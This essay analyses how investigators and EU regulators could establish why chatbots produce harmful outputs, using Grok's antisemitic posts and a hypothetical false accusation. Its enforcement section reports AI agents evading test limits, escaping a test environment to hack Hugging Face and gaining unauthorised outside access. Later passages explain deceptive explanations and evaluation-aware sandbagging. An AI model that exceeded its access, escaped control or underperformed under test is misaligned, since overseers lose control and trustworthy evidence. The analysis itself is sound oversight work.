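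An insider with the whole context could answer part of this well. xAI says its staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible, which sounds like deleting instructions one at a time and rerunning the model. Either of two lines might have been enough to cause the output, as with Berg's two reports, so the staff should also have tried deleting pairs.

Attention maps could suggest whether heads at a hateful word drew on the old instructions or on the user's post. A probe could check whether the activations encoded that the text was hateful, or whether something like OpenAI's toxic persona was active. Patching in activations from a run without the old instructions could show which components carried the effect of those instructions.

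These tests would not justify the word "independent", because they all keep Grok's parameters fixed and change or observe what happens inside the model, so they can't show how another model would have responded. They also can't show why an employee changed the software or how xAI tested the update before it went live. That information would be in code reviews, test results and staff messages.

On 8 July, someone outside xAI could see the conversation on X and the public instructions, but not the outdated instructions that the update had inserted or the inside of the network. If this person had computed Shapley values with an open model as a stand-in, the scores would have divided all the credit among the visible words. The line about political incorrectness might well have ranked first, and the outdated instructions would have been missing. A polite reply from the open model wouldn't have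 ruled out the visible instructions as a cause either, since the reply could have been due to the missing text or to the difference between the models.

An investigator could test the rival explanations by varying the instructions and the model separately. They would generate many replies to each post that Grok answered that night, under every combination of instructions and model, and count the antisemitic ones. The percentages below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

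| Account | Grok, normal instructions | Grok, outdated instructions | Other models, normal instructions | Other models, outdated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions are enough in any model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| The instructions need a model like Grok | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok does this anyway | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

xAI's tests of the instructions cover only the two Grok columns, where the top two rows are identical. "Independent of the model" in the strong sense predicts the top row, and Musk's complaint about garbage fits the middle one better. The investigator should run everything with and without the line about political incorrectness as well, because the old instructions might have been harmless without it. An outsider who obtained the exact instructions could fill in the last two columns using open models.

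If the middle row is right, the next step would be to find out what is special about Grok. xAI could give the same instructions to the pretrained model (with a few example conversations so that it answers as a chatbot) and to versions of Grok from before and after the improvements that Musk announced on 4 July. If only the later version produced the posts, recent fine-tuning would be the most likely cause. If all of them did, Musk's explanation would be more plausible.

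Even then, "garbage" in the pretraining data would be only one possible reason, since models from different companies differ in much more than their data. Musk wrote that xAI's next foundation model, V7, should be much better. If V7 stayed polite under the outdated instructions, that would be encouraging for xAI, but showing that the data were responsible would require comparing two models that differ only in the suspect data. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and an experiment on a model the size of Grok would presumably require far more.

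## What regulators ask for, and whether they can rely on the answer

Nearly everything the public knows about why Grok praised Hitler came from xAI or its owner, and nobody outside the company could rerun its tests. A regulator, by contrast, can demand documents and access, and can fine a company for a misleading reply. But it has to start from the questions in its own laws, and few of those concern why a model produced a particular sentence.

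### The root cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act comes closest. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes it has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

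The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in 2025. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a full incident report includes a root cause analysis. The provider has to describe the outputs responsible and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

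In Anna Berg's case, the inputs would include the context, and the missing check on criminal accusations might count as a failed safeguard. "Factors" is broad enough to include attention heads and training data. But the Code doesn't prescribe a method for finding the factors or a standard of proof, and it doesn't require the provider to name an alternative output. Providers report "to the best of their knowledge", in as much detail as the severity of the incident warrants. A provider could write that the model "confused a witness with a defendant in two retrieved court reports", and this probably wouldn't breach the Code even if nobody had examined the model.

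The timetable also favours quick descriptions over careful explanations. The initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of rights. It has to describe the chain of events but doesn't need a root cause analysis. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and submits the complete analysis within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", meaning that corrective measures have been taken. By then, the provider may well have changed the model whose behaviour it has to explain.

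The Commission also published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to act legal, one would expect the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, a reader can't easily tell whether a missing root cause analysis is late or not due yet.

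Every provider of a model with systemic risk must report, but only companies that sign the Code commit themselves to this list. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that, even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Code on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. The chapter covers providers of models, not companies that build products on them. If Berg's chatbot runs on another company's model, the operator who demanded one confident sentence has no duty under the Code, and the provider that does have a duty may not have kept a copy of the prompt.

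A false accusation may not count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Damage to reputation is not listed, so Berg would have to argue that the accusation breached rules on fundamental rights, such as data protection law. The draft concerns a different group of AI systems, and it counts only significant breaches of those rules on a large scale. If the AI Office took the same view of general-purpose models, 300 false accusations against one woman would probably not be enough, but false accusations against thousands of witnesses might be. Even then, the provider would send its analysis to the AI Office, not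 to Berg.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 requires the date, the reasons and the description within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to give a cause, although they could include one in the description. Both laws concern dangers such as mass casualties, stolen model weights and loss of control, so developers wouldn't have to report a false statement about one person.

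### The "but for" test

The Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for choosing job applicants and assessing credit. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred "in its concrete form" without it. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. In one of the draft's examples, a lender refuses someone a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

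The test determines whether an output caused a harm, without explaining how the model computed that output. Suppose a recruitment system produced the false statement about Berg, and the employer using it withdrew her job offer because of the statement. The statement caused the harm if she would otherwise have kept the offer, which can be established without examining the model's internal computation.

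An investigator could apply the same reasoning one step earlier and ask whether the accusation would have appeared without some part of the context. Either trial report is enough to produce the accusation, so neither passes this test alone. Together they do, because removing both would have prevented the accusation in at least 29 of every 30 runs that made it.

In the earlier example, replacing the operator's prompt with a milder one lowered the probability of an accusation from 0.30 to 0.20, so the original prompt adds 100 accusations in every thousand conversations. The operator could still argue that its prompt probably made no difference to the answer that one particular user read, because the milder prompt would have changed no more than half of the accusing runs (a third or a half, depending on the sampler). A regulator concerned with the system's general safety should care more about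 the 100 extra accusations than about that single answer.

The Commission published the guidance as a draft on 26 September 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the consultation ran until 7 November, and the page still presented the text as a draft in May 2026. Several lists in the guidance end in an ellipsis where examples are still missing, and its wording of the test should not be treated as settled law.

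### Explanations of decisions about people

Two other European rules give rights directly to individuals, and at first sight they look more promising for Berg.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation if a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) has made a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

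The other rule comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. She was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a dispute over what that meant reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22. In February 2025, the judges ruled that the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

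The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible story about credit scoring. The suggestion about different data resembles deletion and has the same weakness when two inputs are redundant. If either of two unpaid bills is enough for a refusal, a company could truthfully tell a customer that paying the first would have changed nothing, and then tell her the same about the second. To give a useful explanation, the company would have to tell her that paying both would have changed the result.

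Both rules concern decisions, but the chatbot only answered a user's question. If nobody acted on the sentence, Article 86 gives Berg no right to an explanation, however widely the sentence spread.

Berg's position improves if someone relied on the output. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment system that summarises applicants' histories, and rejects her because the summary contains the false conviction. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses, so she could ask the employer about the system's role. The employer could answer that the system reported a fraud conviction and that the company doesn't hire people with one. That answer is clear and meaningful, and it lets her prove that the conviction never happened, but it doesn't explain why the model invented it. Her right to ask would also be less certain if the recruiter had only typed her name into an ordinary chatbot, which might not be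 a high-risk system.

The GDPR may apply slightly more broadly. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the same court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Berg's lawyer could argue by analogy that the chatbot made a decision about her if an employer relied heavily on its answer. But a general chatbot's sentence is much less like a decision than a score that a credit agency calculates for lenders. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which fits her complaint better, though a correction doesn't come with an explanation of the error.

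The Act's timetable is a further obstacle. Under the general rule in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Articles 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on the high-risk classification in Chapter III. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on EUR-Lex, postponed that chapter to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. On the most natural reading, Article 86 currently has no systems to apply to. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly. The GDPR has no such delay, so Dun & Bradstreet's duty to explain applies now.

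### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026). Several cases followed quickly. All involved agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. The cases concerned the agents' actions, not false statements about people.

In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tricks for evading the limits on them. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*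 (2026).

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to file the report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, goes through the definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no obvious breach of fundamental rights. The Commission didn't state when the report arrived or which article it came under. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the deadlines in the Code don't cover this kind of event. OpenAI may have filed anyway because the Code expressly provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which Hennis thinks made it easier to report an ambiguous case.

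By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this, and adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

In the most serious cases, both during testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both of them requests for information. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

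In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests.

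Regulators are using their new powers, and they don't just accept what companies volunteer. But questions about security and monitoring give little idea of what the AI Office would accept as a root cause analysis of a sentence a model produced.

### When the company supplies the explanation

A company under investigation has reasons to prefer some explanations to others, and researchers have shown that it could tamper with attribution scores and attention maps.

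Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the way these two attribution methods work. Both rely on altered inputs, and many of these look nothing like real data. The researchers therefore trained a detector to recognise the altered inputs and combined it with two models:

output = biased model(x) if x looks real, harmless model(x) if x looks altered

In one test, the biased model used only race to predict whether real defendants would reoffend. Most of the explanation method's queries went instead to the harmless model, which used a feature unrelated to race. LIME then typically ranked that irrelevant feature as the most important. The trick worked less well against SHAP, but it often hid the bias there too.

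These were small models that classified rows in a table. An operator could try something similar with a chatbot by detecting contexts with missing sentences and making the chatbot answer them more cautiously, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Replacing sentences with natural alternatives would be harder to detect than deleting them. Inspecting the software around the model would also help, since it might contain the detector.

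Attention maps are open to a different kind of manipulation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model was supposed to ignore and added a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ · log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

The penalty grows without limit as the share of attention on the forbidden words approaches 1, and λ sets its strength. One task was to tell from short biographies whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, using data in which gender helped predict the answer. The trained models gave very little attention to words such as "she" but still relied on them, and lost little accuracy. People who saw the manipulated attention maps concluded that the model wasn't using gender.

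This result is stronger than the 2019 finding that different attention weights can give the same output, because here the misleading weights come from a real, working model. But the company has to plan the deception before training. Retraining a large commercial model to mislead a future investigator would be expensive and involve many witnesses, and in most investigations the company has a much cheaper option.

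Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can choose among honest explanations. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for a bug, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. Attribution methods often disagree, and each has settings, such as the baseline, that change the result. There is no agreed correct explanation to compare them with, so a company can choose the method and settings that suit it, and the recipient can't show that the choice was wrong.

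Berg's operator could say that deleting either trial report alone leaves the accusation just as likely, which suggests that the retrieved pages were harmless. It could say that most of the credit goes to the user's question. Or it could compare the full context with one that lacks both reports and conclude that other people's web pages raised the accusation's probability by 0.29. Each finding is correct, but none draws attention to the operator's prompt.

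Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can fine companies for giving incorrect or misleading information, even in reply to a request they were free to ignore. If it demands the information by formal decision, it can also punish an incomplete reply. These rules should deter companies from inventing numbers, but they are less useful against a selective number, because the AI Office would have to know that deleting both reports gives a different answer before it could call the reply incomplete.

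The conflict of interest is only partial, because a company also wants to avoid the next incident, and the Code's clause on admissions of wrongdoing gives it less to fear from reporting this one. But the argument by Bordt and colleagues is persuasive wherever a fine or a lawsuit depends on the answer. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying in advance which token to explain, which alternative to compare it with, what to remove and what to put in its place. It could also have someone else do the calculation. The amended Act allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors, who wouldn't have to use the operator's preferred baseline.

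### Access and evidence

What independent experts can find out about Berg still depends on what the operator and the model's provider have kept and are willing, or obliged, to share.

| What the expert can use | What the expert can do |
|---|---|
| The chatbot as it runs today | Count how often it accuses Berg now |
| The saved context, model version and sampler settings | Recreate the original situation, then remove the reports or soften the prompt |
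| The saved state of the random number generator | Replay the original conversation with one change |
| The model's weights | Run probes and activation patching |
| Training data and earlier versions of the model | Investigate where the tendency came from |
| Staff messages, test results and change logs | Find out who chose the prompt and whether anyone tested it |

Today's chatbot is a poor substitute for the one that produced the harmful output, because the web pages, the operator's prompt or the model itself may have changed since. In its glossary for the Code, the European Commission recognises that one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so a product name in an incident report doesn't identify which version ran. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, stored with each conversation, would identify exactly which weights were used.

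The expert can also check whether the saved material is genuine by rerunning the saved context with the saved model version and random numbers. If this reproduces the original answer word for word, the company has almost certainly handed over the right files. But the right files can also produce a different answer, because tiny numerical differences between computers can change which token the sampler picks.

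For high-risk systems, the Act protects some of this evidence. Under Article 73(6), set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73*, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay. Before informing the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes.

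This is weaker than a duty to leave the system unchanged until someone has examined it, because the provider may make the change after informing the authorities. That is reasonable if the system is still harming people, since leaving it unchanged to preserve the evidence would let the chatbot go on accusing Berg. The operator could meet both needs by saving a complete copy before fixing the live version, which is much easier with software than with a crashed car.

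For general-purpose models, the Code relies on records instead. Signatories keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years. According to the Code, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a provider learns of the incident, so providers have to start collecting it beforehand. But the Code doesn't explicitly require them to store the full context, the sampler's settings or its random numbers, so a provider could keep reports for five years about an answer that nobody can reproduce. Storing every conversation in full would create a privacy problem, because users give chatbots a great deal of private information. Keeping full records for a few weeks, and longer if someone complains, might be a sensible compromise.

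The AI Office has stronger powers over some products. Under the amended Act, it supervises most systems whose model and product come from the same company, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order these companies to give access to their systems, explain them and retain data. Its officials can also question staff during an inspection. This supervision would probably cover Google's AI summaries. A national authority would normally supervise a small operator that built Berg's chatbot on someone else's model.

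Companies will often object that weights and prompts are trade secrets. Under the judgment in C-203/22, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The ruling concerns information about automated decisions, not model weights, but the same arrangement would suit an expert who runs tests on the company's own computers and reports only the results.

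### Are tests and records enough?

There is a good argument that regulators don't need to know what happened inside the model. They approve drugs based on trials, sometimes before anyone understands how the drugs work. In Berg's case, an authority could run the model on the saved context a thousand times and measure the rate of accusations to within about three percentage points. It could repeat the test with a milder prompt, a lower temperature and a filter for criminal accusations. Staff messages and test results would show whether the operator knew about the risk and why it had no filter.

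That would be enough to decide whether to order a change or impose a fine. It would also avoid most of the manipulation described by Slack, Pruthi and Bordt and their colleagues, because the authority would observe what the chatbot does instead of relying on an account of why. The legal texts mostly support this approach. The "but for" test and the court's suggestion about different personal data both concern what would have happened otherwise, which an investigator can often test from outside. The Code mentions techniques that make a model's inner workings more transparent, but only as one optional way to improve evaluations.

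The argument is weaker for rare outputs. If a chatbot makes a certain kind of false accusation once in 100,000 answers, an authority would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With millions of users, that rate could harm many people. A probe or a set of features linked to such accusations might help investigators find the conditions in which the accusations become common, but the investigators would have to confirm any finding by running the model.

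External tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Under the Code, deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. An authority that suspected this could compare the model's activations in tests with those in real conversations, and patch the differences to see whether they change its behaviour.

Neither complication applies to Berg's chatbot. It accuses her in three runs out of ten, and there is no reason to think it is hiding anything. An authority with the saved context, the model version and the operator's emails could probably settle the regulatory question in an afternoon, without examining any attention heads. But if the operator has overwritten the prompt and kept no logs, the authority can't recover the text the model was given, even with full access to the weights.
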